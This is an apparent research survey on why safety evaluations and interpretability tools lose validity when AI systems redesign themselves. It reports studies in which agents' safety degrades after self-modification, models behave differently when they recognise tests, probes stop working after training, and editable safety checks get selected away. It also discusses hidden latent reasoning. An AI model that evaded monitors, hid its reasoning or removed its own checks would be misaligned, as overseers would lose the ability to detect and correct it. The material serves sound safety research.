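A test result can mislead even when no candidate games its score. Evaluation validity is how well a result supports the claim people draw from it, and self-redesign weakens it in three ways. First, a search reports the candidate with the highest score, and that score is usually partly due to luck. Second, most searches rank candidates using small or only briefly trained versions. Third, the system may keep changing after the test.

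### How picking the winner inflates its score

Suppose a search produces 80 versions of an agent, and each would solve 70 per cent of all possible tasks. An evaluator gives each version 100 tasks, and the errors are independent. The standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of 80 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version should score about 81 per cent even though it is no better than the other 79.

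With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.45 points and the best version should score about 73.5 per cent. Testing fewer candidates helps less. With 20 candidates and 100 tasks, the winner should still score about 78.6 per cent. The simplest remedy is to test the winner on a fresh set of tasks, where its expected score is 70 per cent again. A fresh set works only once, because if the developers dislike the result, search again and test another winner on the same tasks, those tasks have become part of the selection.

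Real candidates differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually both better and luckier than average. If true abilities average 70 with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer among 80 candidates should get about 83 on 100 tasks. Its true ability will average about 74, so only 30 per cent of its apparent lead is real.

Most searches give every candidate the same tasks, so the errors in their scores are not independent. Suppose all 80 versions solve the same 60 tasks, none can solve another 20, and each has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. The average is still 70, but luck now affects only 20 tasks, and the best version should score about 75.4. Shared tasks make comparisons between candidates fairer. But if the 100 tasks happen to be easier than the ones users bring, all 80 scores will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal it.

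In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found this kind of inflation in searches for agent scaffolds. The searches had scored each candidate three times on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the researchers scored the selected scaffolds ten times, every automatically designed scaffold's validation accuracy fell. On the test problems, all the automatically designed scaffolds did worse than a hand-written one that asks the model several times and takes the majority answer.

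Current searches still use small tests. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), agents running GPT-6 Astra redesigned a language model over 80 iterations. To save time, the search tested each candidate on 256 questions from each reasoning dataset. For tasks that involved finding a fact in a long text, it used 64 questions per task at each text length. At 70 per cent accuracy, the standard error on 64 questions is 5.7 percentage points, though averaging over many tasks reduces it. The researchers kept one group of tests out of the search entirely, so the results on those tests are free of the bias that comes from selecting designs by their scores.

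Noise in test scores can also come from the computers that run the tests. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which many evaluations ran in parallel and competed for the same hardware, which made the scores less reliable. The ranking changed more than once when the researchers repeated the measurements under better conditions, so they did not use the search scores to choose the final algorithms.

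### Would random search have done as well?

A search that tries hundreds of designs will find some good ones even if its method of proposing them is no better than random choice. Researchers can measure what the method adds by comparing the search's best design with the best one found by random sampling using the same amount of computing.

Early work on architecture search often compared new methods with weak random baselines. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that ENAS, a weight-sharing method, was compared with a single random architecture, and DARTS with 8 random architectures for language and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar built stronger baselines in the same search space. One used early stopping. It trained many random designs for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this. It tried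 more than 300 designs in the two GPU-days that DARTS needed for the language task. Another baseline trained one set of shared weights on random designs and used them to score thousands more.

The table gives results on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and on CIFAR-10. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Lower figures are better in both columns.

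| Method | Perplexity | Image error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as run by the DARTS developers | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |

DARTS had seemed to beat random search by 3.7 points of perplexity. That lead shrank to 0.7 against random search with early stopping and disappeared against random search with weight sharing. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated their weight-sharing search with different random seeds, the perplexity was 56.5, so the order of the top methods depended partly on luck. DARTS kept a small lead on images. The image results from Li and Talwalkar's own runs look slightly better than they should, because they picked the final designs by error on the test images.

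"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found none exactly reproducible. Some had released no code, and none had released the random seeds. Real and colleagues' comparison of AmoebaNet with random search was more thorough than most, but it trained every random design in full, which uses most of the compute on poor designs.

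Searches from 2025 and 2026 meet this standard unevenly. AgentNAS compared evolution with random search over the same list of parts, and evolution did better on only half of the tasks that Jeong and colleagues repeated. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, another evolutionary system, giving each 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-Arch reached a training loss of 4.10 and OpenEvolve reached 4.35, but about 45 of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, compared with 10 of OpenEvolve's. The best of 45 random draws is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 is about 1.5 above, so ASI-Arch would have come out ahead even if its valid designs were no better on average. Producing more valid designs is an advantage, but the comparison doesn't show how well random proposals from the same model would have done.

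*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) comes closer to the standard. An agent running GPT-5.4 edited the training code of a small transformer, with about 100 experiments per run and three to five runs per condition. The models learned from English text, proteins or SMILES strings, which describe molecules as text. Other runs used randomly sampled architectures, or let the agent change only training settings such as the learning rate.

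On English, architecture accounted for 81 per cent of the agent's improvement, but the agent's lead over random architectures was not statistically significant. With so few runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. On SMILES, the agent beat random architectures, but the agent that could change only training settings did better still. The full agent could also tune those settings, while the random runs kept the defaults, so its lead on SMILES may have come from tuning.

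As a simpler alternative to evolving code, Gideoni and colleagues asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. They compared this method with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems at a cost of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A version that showed the model some randomly chosen earlier programs that worked did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem.

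Two findings suggest that how people set up a search often matters more than the search itself. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, changing the human-written formulation improved every method's result by more than any search had.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these simple baselines do not consistently surpass the best evolutionary systems in any of the domains tested, and reports that they did worse in the three domains it examined. It proposes a different simple method that does compete. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Developers of a complicated system have to show that the complications help, so a baseline can be informative without winning. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of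 Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, applies the same reasoning to self-improving agents, arguing that without a comparison at the same budget, nobody can test whether the gains come from self-evolution.

### Do rankings of small models hold for large ones?

A search that ranks small or briefly trained versions works only if full-size training would leave the order roughly the same. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

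ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

Li and Talwalkar trained four architectures from separate DARTS runs for 100 epochs and then for 600. The table gives their percentage error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Architecture | Error after 100 epochs | Rank | Error after 600 epochs | Rank | d² |
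|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.63 | 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 7.67 | 3 | 2.77 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 8.38 | 4 | 3.00 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 7.51 | 1 | 3.05 | 4 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. A search that kept only the leader after 100 epochs would have kept D, which finished last. Four candidates are too few to show that short training misleads in general, since a random order would give −0.4 or lower in 9 of 24 cases. In the language task, the leader after 300 epochs was still the leader after 3,600.

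Wijaya provides better evidence from 20 randomly chosen architectures, each trained for five minutes and for two hours. The rank correlation between the five-minute and two-hour scores was 0.54. If the scores follow a bell curve, two architectures picked at random would rank in the same order after both training times about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Wijaya concludes that short training can identify large improvements but can put similar designs in the wrong order. This is a problem for a search, because its best candidates tend to be similar.

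The ranking of two designs can also reverse at larger sizes, because some designs benefit more from size than others. Suppose design A has an error of 20 per cent, which falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in size, while design B starts at 21 per cent and its error falls by a quarter. After one such increase, A's error is 16 per cent and B's is 15.75 per cent. Repeating the test at the small size would not reveal this, but testing at two or three sizes might.

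Evidence from recent searches for language-model architectures is encouraging but incomplete. Xu and colleagues first tested designs at 20 million parameters, and all five that they trained at 1.3 billion still beat the DeltaNet baseline on average, by 0.07 to 0.97 points. Pepe and colleagues likewise extrapolated from candidates with millions of parameters to models with up to 3 billion. Neither result shows how many better designs the researchers discarded after small trials. To find out, they would have to train some of the rejected designs at full size too.

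All these comparisons measure accuracy or loss, but a safety test may not work at all on a small model. A language model with 20 million parameters can't write working malware, so its failure to do so doesn't show what a model 1,000 times larger with the same design would do when asked.

### When an old result applies to a new version

A test estimates how often a particular system does something on a particular mix of inputs. If the system then changes, the estimate still applies only if several things have stayed the same:

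1. The weights, code and stored notes that shaped the tested behaviour. If one of them has changed, somebody has to show that the change can't affect that behaviour.
2. The mix of inputs. An agent that gains a web browser starts to receive text written by strangers, which the test may never have included.
3. The actions open to the system. A dangerous command does no damage in a chat window but may do a lot in an agent that can run it.
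4. The meaning of the score. If an agent changes its log format, the same scoring code may count something different.

Function-preserving growth meets the first condition at the moment of growth, but only until the next training step changes the weights.

An overseer can sometimes reuse part of an old test result. Suppose an agent acted unsafely on 2 per cent of requests in a test, and then gains a tool that its code calls only for requests involving spreadsheets, which make up 5 per cent of the total. If everything else is identical, the new rate can't exceed 7 per cent. Testing the new agent on spreadsheet requests alone can lower that limit. If it handles 10 per cent of those unsafely, they add 0.5 points, and the overall rate is at most 2.5 per cent, apart from sampling error.

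This reasoning requires a boundary that a reviewer can check in the code. A new standing instruction has no such boundary, because the scaffold puts it in front of every request. An update to the model's weights doesn't have one either.

Chen and colleagues argue that people should check safety whenever an agent's stored material changes and again when the agent reuses it, because permission to store something doesn't imply permission to let it influence decisions. They surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes adapting.

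### How much safety results change in practice

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents that had changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call a harmful, unintended change "misevolution". Only tools and workflow are part of the architecture. The table gives main results in per cent, two for weights and one for each of the others.

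| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After | New architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Tools | Agents using eight different models | Handled a risky task unsafely | Not measured | 65.5 | Yes |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | No, if the notes serve only as information |
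| Weights | SEAgent, based on UI-TARS-7B | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5 | 55.3 | No |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refused to write malicious code | 31.3 | 0.6 | No |

The workflow experiment is the clearest evidence about architecture because the model's weights stayed the same. AFlow searches for arrangements of model calls that score well. It started with a single call for an answer and spent 20 rounds improving the workflow's score on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The winning workflow asked the model for three answers and then had it choose one. On 160 requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 58 to 9 and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent, even though nothing about the new workflow looks dangerous.

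A simple calculation may explain this. If one answer is a refusal 36.3 per cent of the time, three independent answers will all be refusals 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. A selection step that always chose a program over a refusal would therefore produce refusals about 5 per cent of the time, close to the observed rate. The close match may be partly a coincidence, because three answers from one model to the same request aren't really independent. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured more detailed programs. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed messages pretending to do so.

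A safety test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after, since the model had not changed. But the experiment covers only one search with one model. An engineer who added the same three-answer step by hand would probably have seen a similar drop, so the experiment doesn't show that automated redesign is worse than manual redesign. It does show that a test result can stop being valid when the workflow changes. Shao and colleagues also chose the workflow by its score on the HumanEval test set, which may have inflated any gain in coding performance.

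To test tools, they gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and might write a reusable tool to do it. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task in each pair unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time, from 56 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent with GPT-4o, as judged by a language model.

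The experiment shows that inspecting tools isn't enough. In 34.5 per cent of cases the tool was faulty, but in another 31 per cent the tool was sound and the agent used it unsafely. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. When the agent reused it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The experiment didn't include a comparison with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, so it can't show that keeping tools made the agents less safe.

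The memory result comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent. It repaired software for three rounds and summarised what had worked. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused about half of the requests for malicious code, compared with almost all of them before. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety was stable for about 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60, after the agent granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A test at round 50 would have given no warning. However, the incentives in these simulations were sometimes extreme. In the sales version, the simulated customer was told to give a high rating only if the agent lied about the product. The results therefore show how an agent responds to bad incentives but don't measure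 how often it will meet them.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trained itself on tasks that it found difficult. Its rate of unsafe completions on RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents, rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that its unsafe intentions also increased in most categories, so greater skill at using a computer may not fully explain the rise. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent for phishing websites, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent for CAPTCHA checks, which are meant to keep out automated users. These percentages suggest that each category had only about ten cases, so the overall rate is more reliable than the category rates.

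Safety declined more gradually with Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All four models tested became less safe, and the researchers followed two of them for 200 training steps and found that their safety drifted downwards throughout. Both weight experiments show that a safety result can become out of date even when the architecture stays the same. Because they compare a model before and after training, they don't show whether the same amount of training on problems written by people would have done less harm.

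Attempted repairs did not make the old test results valid again. An instruction to consider safety when choosing among the three answers raised the workflow's refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent, still far below the original 36.3. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, compared with 99.4 before it had any memories.

### When models recognise the test

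A result can also fail to carry over because the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Ofria's digital organisms did this without any understanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now more often distinguish test settings from real-world use.

This also makes it harder to compare versions. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 10 per cent of the cases it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of test cases, the measured rate is 8 per cent. If a later version recognises 80 per cent, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent, although users still see unsafe behaviour in 10 per cent of cases. A search for low measured rates would select the later version.

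## Can interpretability methods follow a changing architecture?

Behavioural tests are less informative when a model recognises them, which is one reason to examine its internals as well. But researchers fit interpretability tools to a particular network, and each tool depends on different parts of it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations, the numbers a network's neurons produce for a given input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes how to build one. A researcher picks a layer, records its activations for a few hundred labelled inputs, and finds weights w and an offset b that make w · x + b positive for one class and negative for the other. The list of activations, x, has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe depends on the layer and on what each position in that list means.

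A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector eᵢ detects feature i, and dᵢ is what that feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while penalising large values of fᵢ, so most features stay at zero for any one input. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used 24,576 features to describe 768 activations. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The dictionary describes activations from one place in one model, so its labels can go out of date if further training of the model changes those activations.

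Circuit analysis traces how components work together. A well-known component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In "Ms Okafor thanked the driver, and Ms", it would attend to "Okafor" and help the model predict that name. A circuit diagram refers to particular heads and connections, so it depends on the architecture more directly than a probe does.

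### One probe, three changes

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and a probe flags a request as harmful if 2a − b − 1 is positive. For one harmful request, a = 1 and b = 0.5, so that expression equals 0.5 and the probe flags the request.

Now an algorithm widens the layer by copying the first neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. The layer now produces three numbers, 1, 1 and 0.5, but the probe has only two weights. An engineer could give the copy a probe weight of zero, which keeps the score at 0.5. Suppose training then changes the original's output to 0.5 and the copy's to 1.5. If their outgoing weights are still equal, the rest of the network receives the same total as before, but the probe's score falls to 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and it misses the request.

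Splitting the probe's weight equally between the copies would have kept the score at 0.5, but the engineer has to know which neurons are copies of each other. This repair also doesn't work for methods such as ROOTS, whose new neurons start with random weights instead of copied ones.

Probes on language models usually read the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Adding neurons inside one layer doesn't change the number of values in this sum, so the old probe still runs, and the engineer gets no error message if those values now represent something different.

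**Inserting layers** causes a similar silent failure. If a 24-layer model gains four layers in the middle, the old layer 20 becomes layer 24, and a monitor that still reads layer 20 gets activations from an earlier stage of the computation. Moving the probe to layer 24 restores the old scores exactly if the new layers pass their input through unchanged, at least until the next training step. If the new layers are copies of working layers, they change the activations, so the scores differ even after the probe is moved.

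The hardest case is a search that replaces attention with another mechanism and trains the new network from scratch. Nothing makes the new network order its activations as the old one did. If the two neurons in the example swapped places, the network could compute the same function, but the probe would calculate 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1. A circuit diagram built from attention heads is even harder to reuse, because the new network may have no attention weights to inspect.

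### How well probes and dictionaries carry over

Interpretability tools often keep working after further training when the architecture stays the same. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a language model's benchmark performance from its activations. A probe trained at step 400,000 of one model's training still had an AUC of 0.74 at the end of training, more than two million steps later. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

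Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other had learned to reason by training on text from a stronger model. Both the safe and the unsafe test prompts used alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

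False-positive rates, a more practical measure, were less reassuring. On a second set of prompts, which sounded harmful but were benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models. A probe can still rank prompts well when its threshold is no longer suitable, so an overseer who reuses a probe on a new version should at least reset the threshold.

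Results for dictionaries are similarly mixed. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, while a dictionary for an early Gemma model transferred poorly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports tests of published dictionaries on Gemma models after pruning had removed up to half of their weights. For Gemma 3, the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary failed to reproduce rose from 1.1 to 2.4 per cent with one pruning method. With a cruder method, it rose to 7.7 per cent, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. In that case, an inspector would find many labelled features inactive, even though the connections between neurons were nominally the same.

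Training can also make a probe ineffective. In an experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful text during fine-tuning, although a newly trained probe could still have separated that text from harmless text.

To move a probe between different architectures, researchers first have to translate one model's activations into the other's. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran pairs of models on the same 600 ordinary sentences and found the rotation R that minimises

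Σᵢ ‖R xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average. A probe with weights w in the old model becomes a probe with weights Rw in the new one. The method allows lists of different lengths, and Alpman and Altun avoided the problem of layer numbers by reading every model at 60 per cent of its depth.

They eventually tested six models from four families. The table gives AUCs for the first four models, which are from the Qwen and Gemma families. These results use the simplest kind of probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

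| What the probe detects | Trained on the new model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Truth of statements | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |

One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention like the ones ASI-Arch redesigns. It is in six of the twelve pairs, so the combined scores would have been noticeably lower if moving probes into or out of it had failed completely. They don't show whether it did slightly worse than the other models.

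The weakest result was in predicting the model's own behaviour, which is usually what an overseer of a redesigned system most wants to do. Part of the loss arose because a prompt that led one model to change its answer often didn't have that effect on another. The gap also widened when attackers could try 20 different endings for each malicious prompt. The transferred probe then caught 50 per cent of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a probe trained on the new model.

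Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible translations, including small neural networks. These matched the two models' activations on ordinary sentences more closely, but the transferred probes worked less well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The flexible methods shrank directions along which activations vary little in ordinary text, and probes sometimes rely on those directions. A close overall match between two versions is therefore poor evidence that a particular safety probe still works.

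Translation is mainly useful when nobody has kept the labelled examples. A probe trained on four or fewer labelled examples from the new model did as well as translation at detecting unsafe requests, and one trained on 57 did as well on mathematics problems. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the examples are available.

Crosscoders compare two models more broadly. As Tsatsos describes them, they learn one dictionary for both models and identify which features both share and which only the later one has. An overseer could use that list to decide what to examine first after a redesign.

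### From transformers to Mamba

Wang and colleagues tested how much the architecture itself changes a model's features by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same data. Mamba is a state-space model. It processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, then recorded each feature's activations on a million tokens. They matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with it. The correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. On this measure, replacing attention made little more difference than changing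 the random start. The method depended on the autoencoders, because individual neurons in the two models showed almost no correspondence.

However, the Mamba comparison had an advantage because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates to match. Simple features, such as those that respond to one word or punctuation mark, matched best. Correlations for complex features, which a safety monitor is more likely to need, mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) likewise found no systematic difference between the features of a small Mamba and a small transformer. Neither study shows what happens in a model large enough to be dangerous.

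Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, with layer 6 of Pythia corresponding to about layer 12 of Mamba. This supports Alpman and Altun's choice to match models by the fraction of their depth.

Wang and colleagues also found induction circuits in Mamba that resemble those in transformers, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state only when it processes the next token. An inspector who looked for the information at the token's own position, as they would in a transformer, would look one step too early.

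Circuits seem to carry over less easily than features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines graphs that show how features influence each other. Matching each feature in a graph to a single feature from a run with a different random seed reproduced only 0.22 of the graph, by the paper's measure. Using up to 32 features to stand for each original one raised this to 0.57. If a circuit diagram loses this much between random seeds, an overseer should expect to redraw it when the architecture changes. Some mechanisms also need new tools, such as the sparse autoencoders for recurrent state in *WriteSAE* (2026).

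### Inside language models that grew

Two models with the same architecture can work differently if one of them gained layers during training. *From Growing to Looping* points out that such a depth-grown model ends with the same structure as a model trained at full depth from the start. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) found that the layers of depth-grown models divide the computation differently, based on 24-layer language models with 1.7 billion parameters.

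A small adapter fitted to each layer converted that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. On a task that required following variable assignments, the standard model's predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' predictions kept improving until the last layer. A probe placed at layer 18 because it worked well there in standard models could therefore miss decisions that a grown model makes in later layers.

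The grown models also had a structure that repeated every four layers, matching the size of the blocks added during growth. For instance, the third layer of each middle block drew on the outputs of almost all earlier layers. Swapping two four-layer blocks did relatively little damage to the grown models but badly disrupted the standard model. Reversing the order of four layers hurt the grown models much more, especially when those layers spanned two blocks. An inspector who understands one middle block therefore has a good starting point for understanding the others.

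*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* traces individual attention heads as a model grows by copying layers. The twelve strongest induction heads in a grown model with 3 billion parameters descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong before the first growth step. Knowing which layers were copied, and when, made it possible to trace a component even after its position had changed.

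The history can't replace a fresh inspection. By the end, one of the two strong ancestors had dropped out of the top twelve, although three of its copies were in it. Early growth steps also briefly weakened induction behaviour, so a measurement taken just after one would have been misleadingly low.

Growth from randomly initialised neurons, as in ROOTS, would give an inspector much less to trace.

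### Does automated design make networks harder to read?

Thompson's circuit needed cells with no connection to its output, which suggests that automated design produces structures people can't follow. But *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) found evolved networks that were easier to read than networks trained by gradient descent.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a CPPN, a network that computes a pixel's colour from its coordinates. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm produced the next generation. The site set no target, so visitors chose whatever interested them, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

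Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights by gradient descent until it drew a nearly identical skull. Because the inputs are pixel coordinates, they could display each neuron's activations as a picture and see how each network built up its output. They also varied individual weights and watched the skull change.

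In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one particular weight opened the mouth. In the trained network, the inner layers contained irregular patterns, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation. They attribute the evolved network's order to its history, since its ancestors were symmetrical long before any looked like a skull.

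The comparison covers three pictures, and a network that draws one picture is very simple. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was equally orderly but spread its features over combinations of neurons, and they still found disorder.

The more important limit is that people chose the parents in Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT evolved networks to match fixed Picbreeder images, with no human selection. Those networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Architecture searches and self-modifying agents also optimize a fixed score, so they resemble this experiment more closely than they resemble Picbreeder. The clear structure of the Picbreeder networks therefore gives little reason to expect clarity from a search that rewards only performance.

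Clear structure may also last longer under training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks on one part of their input, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage elsewhere. Picbreeder networks were damaged substantially less than gradient-trained networks that drew the same pictures. An inspector's labels might therefore stay accurate longer in such networks. The advantage depended on the variations suiting the network's existing organisation. In a simpler test with hand-built networks, too large a change could still break that organisation.

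### Reasoning that never becomes text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check these steps without fitting any tool to the model's internals. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that architectures which reason in hidden states could remove this opportunity.

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to output intermediate results as tokens and read them in the next pass. A looped model can run the same layers several times before it produces a token, keeping the intermediate results in its activations. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits.

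An architecture search could adopt such a loop because it scores well. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, one of the 3-billion-parameter designs runs eight of its layers twice. It has fewer distinct weights than a standard model of the same effective depth, but it answered more school mathematics problems correctly. A search that rewarded only accuracy and small size would select the loop even if it made the model's reasoning less readable.

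The looped model still wrote out its solutions and repeated its layers only once, so this result doesn't show that reasoning moved out of the text. The model was also still open to inspection, since its strong induction heads appeared in both passes through the repeated layers.

Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, for example, announced changes of direction that it never made. But if written reasoning disappears, overseers have to rely more on probes and dictionaries, which they may need to refit after each redesign.

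### Code changes that arrive too fast to read

A change to an agent's scaffold is much easier to read than a change to a network, because it consists of code and plain instructions. Zhang and colleagues logged and published every prompt, tool call and code change in their hyperagent experiments. Some of the redesigned agents were arguably clearer than the originals. For paper review, the agents replaced vague instructions to be "rigorous" with checklists and explicit decision rules. One agent wrote a function that a programmer could check in a minute. It subtracts the average of older scores from the average of recent ones, and a comment explains that a positive result means improvement.

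Zhang and colleagues nevertheless warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". In their own experiments, five runs of 100 iterations produce up to 500 modified agents for each method. If each change took half an hour to review, one reviewer would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to check all 500. With a lineage record, the reviewer could read only the changes that led to the agent someone wants to use. Fifteen such changes would take seven and a half hours.

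Even a careful reader can't always predict what a change will do, because much of a scaffold consists of instructions to a language model. For example, the change that corrected the overly lenient paper reviewer added an instruction to reject borderline cases, and the accompanying note gave a target of rejecting 55 to 65 per cent of papers. Someone reading the change can confirm that the instruction fits the target, but has to run the agent to find out how many papers it rejects.

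## Which technical safeguards have been tried, and how well do they work?

Developers of self-redesigning systems use many safeguards but have measured the effects of only a few. Figures exist for hidden tests, AI models that review code changes, and instructions meant to restore an agent's caution. Isolated execution, version histories and limits on what a system may change are normal practice, but developers seldom compare runs with and without them. There is even less evidence on how well human approval works.

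### Why an editable safeguard tends to disappear

Suppose an agent has 100 minutes for a set of tasks and its code spends ten of them checking its commands for danger. A version without the check has ten more minutes to earn points. If the score ignores dangerous commands, the search will tend to keep that version. This can happen without the agent or anyone else wanting the check gone, because selection works against any code that takes time without earning points.

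In 2026 surveys, Pu and colleagues warn in general terms about systems that can change their own auditing or rollback. Chen and colleagues add that safeguards also influence how an agent later evolves, since each rejection or repair alters which changes it can propose and keep next.

The obvious remedy is to put the safeguards where the system can't edit them. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a research agent with a similar design. The agent may rewrite its "genome", which contains its prompts, tools, skills and procedure for making changes. It can't write to the "kernel", which contains the scoring programs, private tests, archive, budget and acceptance rules. The kernel also records tool calls, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a log written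 by the agent's own code.
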